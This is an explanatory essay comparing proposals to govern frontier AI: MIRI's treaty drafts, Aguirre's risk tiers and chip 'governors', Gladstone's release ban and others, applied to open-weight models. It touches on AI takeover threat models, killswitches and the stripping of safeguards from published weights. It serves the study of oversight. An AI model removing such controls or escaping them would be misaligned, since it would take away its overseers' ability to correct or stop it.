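A cap on compute would become weaker every year if researchers kept finding better methods. Under Article VIII of both drafts, an international office would therefore classify restricted research as either "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, or "banned", which they would have to prohibit.

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give several reasons for making an exception. The steady threefold improvement each year would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Finally, a method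 quite unlike deep learning might need so few chips that monitoring chips would achieve little.

The treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts more research than MIRI's other draft. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would increase their abilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers all research into forms of AI other than machine learning, and training methods designed for widely available or consumer hardware.

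The November article restricts methods for training general-purpose systems only if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required. It no longer restricts every alternative to machine learning. It restricts distributed training only if it would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the compute limits. The article explicitly permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Both drafts restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them.

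The narrower wording would matter in practice to people who work with open models, many of whom try to fine-tune them on a single consumer graphics card. The September draft would restrict research into better ways of doing this. Such research would often be legal under the November draft, although the notes mention research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as something governments might need to restrict later.

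Both drafts also forbid governments to publish, teach or fund banned research. Each government must also stop everyone in its territory from conducting such research. The notes to the November draft suggest starting with restrictions on publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the United States, a ban on publication might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. The government went to court in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

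The ban on publishing research would still let a company publish the weights of a model like Heron Mini, which inspectors have checked for approved techniques, because the weights would contain no banned method. But if the company had secretly invented a far more efficient architecture, publishing the model would reveal the design, which could count as sharing banned research. The technical reports that usually accompany open releases would be a more common problem, since developers often use them to explain how they improved their training methods.

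### Why publishing weights remains legal

Both of MIRI's drafts cap training, but neither forbids a developer to publish the weights of a model trained within the limits. Article IV restricts training, Articles V to VII cover the location, production and use of chips, and Article VIII covers research. The 2026 conference paper describes the same limits on training, chips and research, and adds no rule about release.

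Article XIII comes closest to addressing who may have a model. It lets the agreement's staff test models trained within the limits, but other governments get access to a model they did not train only if its owner grants it. This protects the owner's secrets but doesn't require the owner to keep any, and an owner who publishes the weights grants access to everyone.

The November paper mentions open models outside the articles. The notes to Article IV say it is not feasible to stop people from using the large models whose weights are already public. An appendix on what governments could do now suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and evaluations, in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also recommends that a US agency assess what open-source models mean for national security. A standard for open weights might eventually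 become a condition for release, but the appendix does not describe what the standard would contain, and nothing in the agreement depends on it.

The lack of a release ban fits the drafters' reasoning. They mainly worry that somebody will build an AI capable of taking control from humanity, so they try to prevent anyone from training a system anywhere near that capable. If they succeed, every new model will be too weak to pose that danger even when published. A release ban would matter only if the training cap were high enough to allow models that were safe on a company's servers but dangerous once published.

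This argument depends on the cap being low enough, and a mistake would be hard to correct. The technical body can pause a training run, but neither draft lets it withdraw a finished model that complied with the rules, and it could not recall public copies anyway. A model may also become more capable after its release without further training. Scher and colleagues suggest that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on important tests. The technical body could then lower the thresholds for future models, but people would keep the one they had downloaded.

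Inspectors could perhaps block open releases indirectly. Either country's inspectors can refuse a training run in the middle band, and the November draft does not require their reasons to concern the training itself. They might refuse runs by any company that plans to publish its weights. The treaty itself does not ban open release, and a ban imposed this way would apply only above 10²² FLOP. Under the September draft, the agency could also delay a run, but a government could appeal to a wider council.

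The drafts leave a larger gap for models that companies trained before the agreement and kept private. The treaty would forbid OpenAI to train a successor above the cap, but neither draft would clearly forbid it to publish the weights of its existing frontier models. Article I bars governments from permitting activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and one could argue that such a release would do that. But the article refers to activities "as described in this Agreement", and no later article describes releasing weights. According to the notes, it is somewhat reassuring that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence merely by running, but monitoring inference would get harder the longer governments waited and the more capable AI became.

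Scher and colleagues suggest that, if necessary, the coalition could deny countries outside the agreement API access to AI models. Publishing a model's weights would also make this measure ineffective for that model.

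## What does Keep the Future Human permit and forbid?

Anthony Aguirre's cap on training compute is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so his plan needs other rules to stop companies from building dangerous systems below the cap. His first version, *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), relied mainly on limits to the compute developers could use to train and run a model. *Keep the Future Human*, the longer essay that followed in March 2025, keeps such limits as a backstop against superintelligence and adds safety standards and stricter liability to deal with AGI.

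*How to not build AGI*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* with most of the proposals, explains that compute limits aren't enough because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Aguirre thinks that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre treats AGI as a combination of three properties: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. *Keep the Future Human*'s *Compute accounting technical details* and the appendices that follow it give a definition and examples of each:

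| Property | A system is strong in it if it... | Examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | can perform long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people can easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | performs a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
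| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, MuZero learns to play games, and o3 is a reasoning model from OpenAI.

Aguirre would regulate the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence because he thinks the most acute risks come from systems with all three. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too weak to do much damage. A highly intelligent general system that only answers questions leaves the decisions to people. A system with all three properties could replace the person who was supposed to be in charge of it.

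*Engineering the future*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, calls systems that stay outside this overlap and under human control "Tool AI". Aguirre expects them to provide almost everything people want from AI, though curing all diseases would take longer. He hopes strict rules for the overlap will lead developers to build tools instead.

Staying outside the overlap may be difficult. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly improving a system in one respect tends to improve it in the others, and that a very general and capable model may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models that are bad at planning, or "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do.

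### The five risk tiers

The number of properties a system has determines its tier, except that anything above the compute caps goes in the top one:

| Tier | Systems in it | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; national authorities may require a safety case |
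| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees this limit on risk and shows that the system is secure, shares human values, resists misuse and stays under control, with a killswitch nobody can remove |
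| RT-4 | Any system above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of inference | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban on RT-4 systems would last until countries agreed to raise the caps. RT-3 systems would be legal in principle, but Aguirre says nobody knows how to make AGI reliably obedient or give it values that are good for humanity. Until somebody does, no company could honestly meet the requirements for deploying an RT-3 system.

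Some systems end up in odd tiers. MuZero, which plays chess and video games, is general and intelligent by Aguirre's definitions, so it would need registration and independent audits. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence and falls in RT-1. An expert virology system might also fall in RT-1, although it could help someone design a pathogen. Aguirre recognises this and says such a system should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive.

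He also expects disputes about where the lines fall, since people disagree about what AGI is. One advantage of his definitions over a compute threshold is that a small model matching human experts in many fields would reach RT-2 however little compute it took to train.

### Open models in the tiers

None of the tiers bans open release. The plan's most direct rule on the subject, in a note to *Keep the Future Human*, is that there should be "no exemption from safety criteria for open-weight models". Regulators should assume that people will remove every guardrail they can from a widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance that the weights will stay secure. A company with poor security could therefore get little credit for keeping its model private.

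Aguirre does not assign any open model to a tier, so what follows is inferred from his definitions and examples. Publishing a model's weights presumably counts as deployment, because he wants licensing to prevent the release of a system until its developer has shown that it is safe.

GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre counts it as neither autonomous nor expert-level, which puts it in RT-1. No general-purpose model could be in RT-0, since generality alone is enough for RT-1. A company could train a model similar to GPT-4 without approval and probably publish it. A national authority might ask for a safety case, and the company would then have to argue that the model is fairly harmless even without its guardrails, which seems feasible for a model with GPT-4's abilities.

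A passive general model that also matched human experts would be in RT-2. Authorities would have to approve its safety case "wherever the model can be used". A developer could keep a closed model out of a country that refused approval. But people can use public weights anywhere, so a single country's refusal could block publication if regulators took the wording literally.

Publishing such a model might also move it from RT-2 to RT-3, because the definition of autonomy includes systems that people can easily make autonomous. A company can keep an expert-level model passive by refusing to connect it to tools or let it run unattended, but once the weights are public, anyone can connect it to tools and train it to act. If Aguirre is right that general, capable models are hard to keep passive, few of them could be published under RT-2.

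RT-2 would also include agents that are general and autonomous but less capable than human experts. The developer of a small open agent would need a safety case and an audit, but could argue that the agent was too weak to do major harm.

An open model in RT-3 would need a killswitch that the people who download it could not remove. People who run a model on their own computers can delete a switch from the software around it, and they could probably use fine-tuning to remove one trained into the weights. Robustness against malicious use presents the same difficulty, so published weights could hardly meet RT-3's conditions for release. The strongest open models already carry out long cyberattacks in tests, so their developers would struggle to claim that the models are passive and belong in a lower tier.

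### Compute limits and distilled models

Aguirre sets separate limits for the total compute used in training and the speed at which a system runs:

| Rule | Training compute | Inference speed | H100s needed for that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | About 1,000 |
| Developers may escape strict liability because of low compute | Below 10²⁶ FLOP at most | Below 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at most | About 10,000 |
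| Nobody may train or run the system | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | About 100,000 |

In March 2025, the training cap was higher than the compute used to train any existing system. Training GPT-4 took about twice the compute at which reporting begins, so a company that trained a similar model would have to report it, even though RT-1 requires nothing before training. Reports would begin as quarterly good-faith estimates and become more rigorous over time.

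The caps would weaken as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI systems, developers would need about a hundredth of the compute for the same performance after five years. Aguirre would let regulators adjust the caps, but he concedes that the caps would not stay useful for long at that rate.

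*Keep the Future Human* defines training compute more broadly than most. The count for a fine-tuned model includes the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of any data. For a distilled model, it includes the training of the larger model that produced the examples. Discarded training runs don't count.

Suppose that the company from the earlier examples trains Heron Mini on examples from a large closed model. The large model took 6×10²⁶ FLOP to train, producing the examples took 10²³, and training Heron Mini itself took 5×10²³. The total is:

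6×10²⁶ + 10²³ + 5×10²³ = 6.006×10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 1,200 times the compute of Heron Mini's own training run, which alone would be far below the reporting threshold. Because the teacher's compute also counts, the company has to report Heron Mini and can't use low compute to escape strict liability. If Heron Mini also learned from a second, unrelated model of the same size, the total would be about 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP, and the company could not legally train it even though each teacher was legal.

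The rule closes a gap in MIRI's drafts, which do not seem to count the compute that went into a teacher model. But a developer that trains a model on a closed model's API outputs may not know how much compute went into the closed model. Aguirre wants companies eventually to attach a cryptographically verified compute total to every output, which would supply this figure. People who run an open model privately could leave the total off.

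AI-written text on the web causes another problem. Aguirre would trace an output back through every computation that could have affected it, stopping only where a human made a significant change. If regulators applied this strictly, a company that trained on recent web pages would have to count the compute used to train every chatbot that wrote some of them. The total could reach the cap even if the company never intended to distil another model.

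### Strict liability and the ways out of it

Aguirre expects industry to oppose serious regulation and notes that the EU's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. He argues that liability could come sooner because developers are already liable for damage they cause, and legislators would only need to clarify the rules for the most dangerous systems.

His liability rules would treat building or operating a system with all three properties as "abnormally dangerous", like transporting explosives. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. It would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to divide the payment among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

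The rules cover those who create, provide or host a model but exempt end users. A company that published an AGI would therefore be liable for harm it could not detect or stop, and a site that distributed the weights might be liable too. This could deter open release even before a regulator set up the tiers.

A developer can qualify for a safe harbour, and so return to ordinary fault-based liability, by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. It needs a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act by itself "even under modest modification", which would exclude most strong open models for the reasons given above.

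The safe harbour for low compute is much easier to use, since the developer only has to supply credible estimates of training compute and maximum inference speed. Kimi K2.5's training compute was less than a tenth of the highest threshold Aguirre would allow. Unless the compute used to train a much larger teacher model also counted, Moonshot could avoid strict liability even if Kimi K2.5 had all three properties. The developer of an open model can't control how many chips other people use to run it, but few people have the 10,000 or so H100s needed to exceed the speed limit. Until the tiers took effect, liability alone would do little to discourage open releases of this size.

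Aguirre also wants courts to be able to halt training or inference that clearly endangers the public. Such an order could stop a company's servers but would be much harder to enforce against thousands of private copies.

### The governor in the chips

To enforce the caps, Aguirre would build controls into AI chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, so that it could sign messages and recognise genuine instructions. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could then do several things remotely:

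- **Find the chip.** The governor sends a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres.
- **Restrict its connections.** The chip connects only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- **Meter its work.** The governor licenses a certain amount of computation, after which the chip needs new permission. Withholding permission turns the model off.
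- **Limit its speed.** The governor can stop a model from running faster than a set rate.
- **Verify training.** The hardware can produce proof of which code, data and amount of compute went into a model.

Chips could require permission from several governors, so that no single company or country controlled whether they run. Aguirre says that the oversight could be limited to data about chip use, without direct access to models or their data, and that existing chips have the features needed for a first version.

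The United States would first ask companies to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year, it would require makers of AI chips to include the controls, and clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a governor. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Eventually, the chips would report their computation directly to the agency as well.

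These controls would not provide the non-removable killswitch that RT-3 requires for most copies of an open model, because the threshold is too high. A trillion-parameter model can run on 16 H100s, which have about a sixtieth of the computing speed at which a governor's permission becomes necessary. Even in a large data centre, a governor that measured only the amount of computation could not identify which model was running. To switch off every copy of one open model, governments would have to apply the controls to much smaller clusters and require chips to identify the model they run.

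Aguirre writes that the limits apply mainly to hardware and are therefore compatible with "decentralized" or "public" AI. That is true of the caps, which treat open and closed models alike. The tiers are harder on open developers, who have to meet the same safety standards without control over copies of their models.

### Open models and concentrated power

Aguirre worries that AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments, but in *Keep the Future Human* he is sceptical of open models as a remedy, partly because people can strip out their safety measures. He also points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. The comparison is selective, since the open-source system Linux runs most web servers, but it shows that open-source software can coexist with dominant companies.

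*Keep the Future Human* proposes spreading AI's benefits by means other than open release. Governments or nonprofits could develop AI for the public, under democratic oversight and strong safety constraints. AI companies could pay the people whose data they use, and governments could invest some of the tax they collect from those companies in a fund that pays dividends to citizens. None of this requires publishing weights. A public developer could offer its model as a service and still be able to fix or withdraw it.

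In the same chapter, Aguirre says that preventing misuse of powerful tools will require "strong restrictions as to what can be publicly released", similar to those on information about nuclear weapons and explosives. This is the closest he comes to a release ban. He doesn't name a threshold or a tier, but the restrictions would apply to Tool AI, so they could cover models well short of AGI. He adds in a note that any capability people develop will probably spread in the long run, because software is easy to copy. He wants to slow that spread until society has better defences.

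### What changed after Close the Gates

The 2024 essay already contained the demand for strong restrictions on public release. It called the open release of a smarter-than-human system "astonishingly reckless" and criticised the idea of simply publishing very powerful systems and hoping for the best. Its example limits were mostly stricter:

| | *Close the Gates* (September 2024) | *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) |
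|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Inference cap | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Registration of training runs | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Clusters that need regular permission | From 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | From 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Risk tiers | None | Five |
| Special liability | For AI that impersonates people | For AI with all three properties |

In 2024, Aguirre wanted to keep AI at roughly human level. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 needed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, and argued that people can't supervise a system that works much faster than they do. He therefore proposed a cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The 2025 cap is 10,000 times higher, perhaps because the new tiers and liability rules were supposed to handle systems near human level. The old cap would also have become outdated, since Aguirre predicted that a top consumer graphics card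 might reach it in a decade or so.

The higher limits make a large difference to people who run open models themselves. About ten H100s reach 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so under the 2024 plan someone with 16 would have needed regular permission to keep using them. That would have let regulators switch off many private copies of the largest open models, but the 2025 thresholds would not.

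## Which other proposals restrict open general models, and by what rule?

None of the three main plans bans publishing the weights of a defined class of models. Aguirre's call for "strong restrictions" on public release comes closest, but it sets no threshold. An earlier plan, funded by the US State Department, recommends that the government consider such a ban.

### Gladstone AI's release ban

In November 2022, the State Department commissioned a $250,000 report on AI risk from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees. The company spoke with more than 200 officials, experts and AI company employees, and delivered *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) in February 2024. The report does not represent the department's views.

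Harris and colleagues worry both that people will use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers will lose control of it. They want the executive branch to impose interim safeguards first. Congress would then create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and an international agency would later monitor similar rules in other countries.

TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes a report recommending that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with possible jail time for violators. The report only recommends considering this ban, and a new agency would set the thresholds. The ban appears in the full report but not in its executive summary.

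The full report illustrates the idea with four tiers. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, summarises them as follows, though the entries on publishing are partly his inference:

| Tier | Example threshold | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ FLOP | The developer may presumably publish the weights |
| 2 | From 10²³ FLOP | The developer must test it on MMLU; whether it may publish the weights is unclear |
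| 3 | From 10²⁴ FLOP, or a score of 70% on MMLU | The developer must protect the weights, so it presumably may not publish them |
| 4 | From 10²⁵ FLOP | Nobody may develop it for now |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. The test would cover some efficient models that fall below the compute threshold, and ControlAI's benchmarks, which it doesn't name, are meant to do the same. But a score of 70% is a very low threshold for banning publication, since it is about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

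Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that the numbers are only examples of how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that the field changes too quickly for a report to recommend fixed ones. TIME also presents the training cap as an example, but places it just above the compute used for GPT-4. But Tier 4 begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that.

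### Breakout time

Harris and colleagues base their example thresholds on "breakout time", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing ones. Their example rules aim to make matching GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions, which would give a government that learned of a secret project some time to respond.

Breakout time depends on how much hardware people can gather without a licence. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, about 450 H100s could perform the 2.1×10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 in 18 months. A regulator using those assumptions would therefore try to stop any unlicensed group from gathering more than 450.

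That calculation also shows why a plan built around breakout time needs a release ban. If a company publishes a model as good as GPT-4, everyone else's breakout time falls from 18 months to the time it takes to download the model. Chip controls would still slow the training of a better model, but they would no longer protect the lead that the thresholds were meant to preserve.

Limits on chips and training also become less effective as algorithms improve, so the Gladstone plan has the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. It mentions FlashAttention, which speeds up a basic operation in language models, and DPO, a simple way to fine-tune a model on people's preferences. Both are popular with developers of open models. The idea resembles MIRI's research restrictions, but Harris and colleagues concede that it could hurt American companies and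 might not be feasible.

### Why Gladstone would ban release instead of regulating use

Edouard Harris told TIME that open source is "generally a wonderful phenomenon" and that he and his co-authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives to a ban. They were persuaded by how cheaply people can strip a model's safeguards once they have its weights. A model that looks safe on release could become dangerous later, and by then, he said, "all you can do is just take the damage". He has also presented controls as a way to scale up open releases safely, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*.

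The full report concludes that controlling how people distribute or use open models after publication doesn't work. It also warns that a model's good record as a closed service is weak evidence that it would be safe to publish. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that the evidence is much better if a clearly stronger model is already public. A ban based only on training compute would not take that evidence into account, and could stop a company from publishing a model weaker than one anyone can already download.

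Liability is another reason for the ban. According to the report, existing law provides no way to hold an open model's creator responsible if criminals use the model to cause serious harm. Harris and colleagues would therefore give developers a duty of care that includes safeguarding the weights of advanced models. Mowshowitz reads this duty alone as a ban on open weights, since a developer that publishes them has plainly failed to safeguard them. Developers could also opt into Tier 3, accepting its stricter rules in exchange for protection from strict liability. This would be of little use to open developers, because Tier 3 presumably forbids publication.

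The plan includes emergency powers to suspend licences, order companies to stop using certain capabilities, or impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the government had acted without good reason. Like ControlAI's shutdown orders, these powers would not affect copies of a model that are already public.

### Objections to the thresholds

Mowshowitz supports the tiers but thinks the example thresholds are far too low. He doubts that publishing GPT-3.5 would have done much harm, and argues that banning development at the level of GPT-4 would force companies to withdraw existing models or give those models a permanent monopoly. He would set the threshold for requiring developers to protect weights no lower than 10²⁵ FLOP, and more likely at 10²⁶, and would not ban training below 10²⁷. Aguirre also chose 10²⁷ a year later.

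One reader replied that a threshold must be low enough to remain useful after algorithms improve, and that regulators are unlikely to ever lower it. Another pointed out that a legal limit on compute would push researchers to use compute more efficiently.

Kimi K2.5 supports the first reader's objection. Its training compute would have put it in Gladstone's Tier 3 and made it illegal to publish. Under Mowshowitz's proposed thresholds, its compute alone would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing it, even though it is far more capable than GPT-4. Whether that counts against his thresholds depends on how much harm Kimi K2.5 has caused or could cause. But the example shows that a limit that seemed generous to open developers in 2024 would have restrained them much less by 2026.

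Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training cap. He was more sympathetic to the worry about open weights, but asked whether a ban would simply make the open-source community move to Europe.

In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions on open weights were warranted. It left open the option of restricting future classes of models if their risks outweighed their benefits, and wanted the government to collect better evidence in the meantime.

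### Licences in the Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 that also sorts AI systems into tiers. Under the definitions Mowshowitz quotes in *RTFB*, a system is initially of low concern if its final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A system at or above that threshold is of medium concern unless it belongs in a higher tier.

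Medium-concern systems have a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks. If they are "somewhat more powerful or somewhat less well-controlled than expected", they might help people develop bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents. A regulator could reasonably treat the same model as less well controlled, and therefore riskier, when its weights are public.

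The phrase "final training run" could also leave loopholes. A company might argue that its final run was a short round of fine-tuning, or that the bill ignores the compute used to train a teacher model. Aguirre's accounting rules would close both loopholes because they count the compute used for the original training and for the teacher.

One of the people behind the group's proposals said in an online discussion that they wanted to stop developers from advancing the frontier of open models, but did not want to remove existing ones. They also planned a fast-track exemption for systems that met the technical definition but were clearly harmless. The government could refuse permission once a system reached the threshold, which the drafters deliberately set well below the level at which they expected a catastrophe.

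Another argument for restricting open release came up in the same discussion. If governments halted AI development worldwide, people who wanted to continue in secret could start from the best open model instead of training one from scratch. Each stronger open release would make a future halt harder to enforce. MIRI's cap on post-training addresses this problem, but a more capable starting model would need less post-training.

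### Export controls and testing

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre directs, would use export law to restrict some open releases. The ENFORCE Act is a bill to let the US government control exports of AI systems. The institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) supports the bill on condition that Congress closes loopholes for "open publication of model weights".

American export controls generally exempt technology that is already public. If the Commerce Department forbade a company to send a model to customers in China, the company might still be able to publish the weights, and those customers could then download them. If Congress removed the exemption, publishing the weights would count as exporting them to every country. The company could keep selling access to approved customers but could not publish the model.

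An export rule of this kind would therefore effectively ban the open release of the models it covered. The roadmap doesn't set a threshold, so the government would decide which models to control. In principle, it could control a small biological model but not a much larger chatbot.

The Future of Life Institute also wants thorough testing of advanced systems with open weights, and special tests for models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. An open model could meet these conditions for release, but how hard that would be depends largely on how the tests are done. Refusal training may be enough to pass if testers only ask the model dangerous questions, but if they first fine-tune it as an attacker would, the developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

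The institute also proposes prohibiting developers from training models on the most dangerous biological research and other easily misused work, and restricting the use of such research even for narrow models. This would make the harder test easier to pass, because filtering training data can withstand tampering better than refusal training does. None of the three main plans has a comparable rule, although the technical body in MIRI's November draft can inspect all the training data for larger runs.

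### Plan A and consumer hardware

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors intended as a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Like MIRI's treaty, a delay of that length has to withstand years of better algorithms. Suppose that creating superintelligence in 2030 would take 10²⁸ FLOP, and that the necessary compute falls by a factor of three each year, the historical trend that MIRI cites. Ten years later, a developer would need:

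10²⁸ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7×10²³ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about four months. The starting figure is invented, and the trend might slow if governments restricted research, but the example shows how hardware that seems harmless at the start of a long delay could become dangerous later. The *Plan A* scenario raises the possibility of tighter restrictions if consumer demand for computing power and the supply to meet it grow quickly.

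Restrictions on consumer hardware would affect open models even without a rule about weights, because many people run and fine-tune these models on home computers. Mowshowitz argued in 2024 that if powerful open models spread, governments would have to control every device capable of running them, or at least every device capable of fine-tuning them. On this view, limiting a few large developers early would spare everyone else much more intrusive rules later. The argument is strongest for models that could do catastrophic harm when run on a home computer, and it is not clear that current models could.

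### Open release after a period of exclusivity

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposed a way for advanced models to become open eventually. He presented it as a first draft and a personal view in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (Avin, 2023). The blueprint is a flow chart, titled *AI Regulation*, that follows a model from the decision to train it until several years after launch. It applies to fewer than 1% of developers.

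Before training, a cloud provider checks that the developer isn't on a sanctions list. The developer then assesses the risks of the planned model, an auditor reviews the assessment, and the national regulator receives a report. What happens next depends on the level of risk:

- **Low:** The developer may go ahead under ordinary law.
- **High:** The developer needs a licence or the approval of a recognised peer-review process.
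- **Very high:** Nobody may train the model, and doing so is a serious crime.

A licensed developer starts with a small version and trains larger ones in steps, sending each to outside evaluators. It must stop if the model behaves in unexpectedly dangerous ways. Before deployment, experts try to elicit harmful behaviour and the public can comment. If the benefits outweigh the risks, the developer offers the model through a controlled channel such as a monitored API.

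An exclusivity period of "some years" then begins, during which the developer sells access, watches for misuse, fixes problems and sets up a system for reporting incidents. When the period ends, an outside auditor reassesses the model in light of how people have used it and how society has changed. If the auditor finds the model safe enough, the developer or somebody else releases it as open source. If the model still seems dangerous, a national body or an international consortium takes over and runs it.

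The period of exclusivity imitates a drug patent. When a patent expires, other companies may make cheap generic versions of the drug. Avin leaves the length of the exclusivity period to a competition authority and a government body responsible for risk. His blueprint is meant to address concentrated power as well as accidents and misuse, so a permanent monopoly for the developer would defeat one of its purposes. None of the three main plans has a schedule for reviewing closed models and opening the safe ones.

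In effect, Avin combines a temporary release ban with a release condition, and adds a training ban that depends on risk instead of compute. He notes that there was no agreed compute threshold for dangerous models in 2023, and that an earlier paper he contributed to had tentatively suggested 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator would have to define high and very high risk and regularly revise the definitions.

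With a three-year period, OpenAI's GPT-4 would have been due for its audit in March 2026. By then, Moonshot had published the more capable Kimi K2.5. The auditor would have had little reason to keep GPT-4 closed, and few developers would have had much use for it, though historians and safety researchers might still have wanted to study it.

If every country had followed the blueprint, Moonshot would have had to keep Kimi K2.5 closed until about 2029, and GPT-4 might have been one of the strongest open models when its weights were released. The audit would then have mattered much more, because auditors could not have pointed to a better model that was already public. They would have had to judge what strangers could do with GPT-4 using the post-training methods of 2026, and guess at later methods. The blueprint doesn't address malicious use by unknown, well-resourced groups, which would be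 among those best able to improve a model once its weights were public.

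## Where would each plan place the same model?

Under Avin's blueprint, assessors would judge each model individually, so nobody could predict from a model's size how it would be treated. Most of the other plans have thresholds or tiers, so readers can work out roughly how each would treat a given model. The comparison below covers six models, five of which already exist, and assumes that each plan is already in force when the developer decides to train.

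### Six models and their training compute

The small language model in the comparison is imaginary. It has a billion parameters and learns from a trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers together and then by six to estimate training compute:

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6×10²¹ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are much larger. Scher and colleagues, who use Epoch AI's data, put them at 3×10²⁴ and about 5×10²⁴ FLOP.

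EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds* estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 took about 4×10²⁵ FLOP. The rule of thumb gives a similar figure, 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is currently the strongest open model, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute. Training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, and Moonshot probably used more for the newer model.

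The narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) estimates that AlphaFold's training used a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4's. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that is about 2×10²⁰ FLOP, or a thirtieth of what the small language model needs.

| Model | ControlAI's US proposal | MIRI's November draft | Aguirre's tiers | Gladstone's example tiers |
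|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, 6×10²¹ FLOP | Train: yes, with a short safety case. Publish: probably | Train: yes, without a report. Publish: yes | RT-1. Train: yes. Publish: yes, with a safety case if an authority asks | Tier 1. Train: yes. Publish: presumably |
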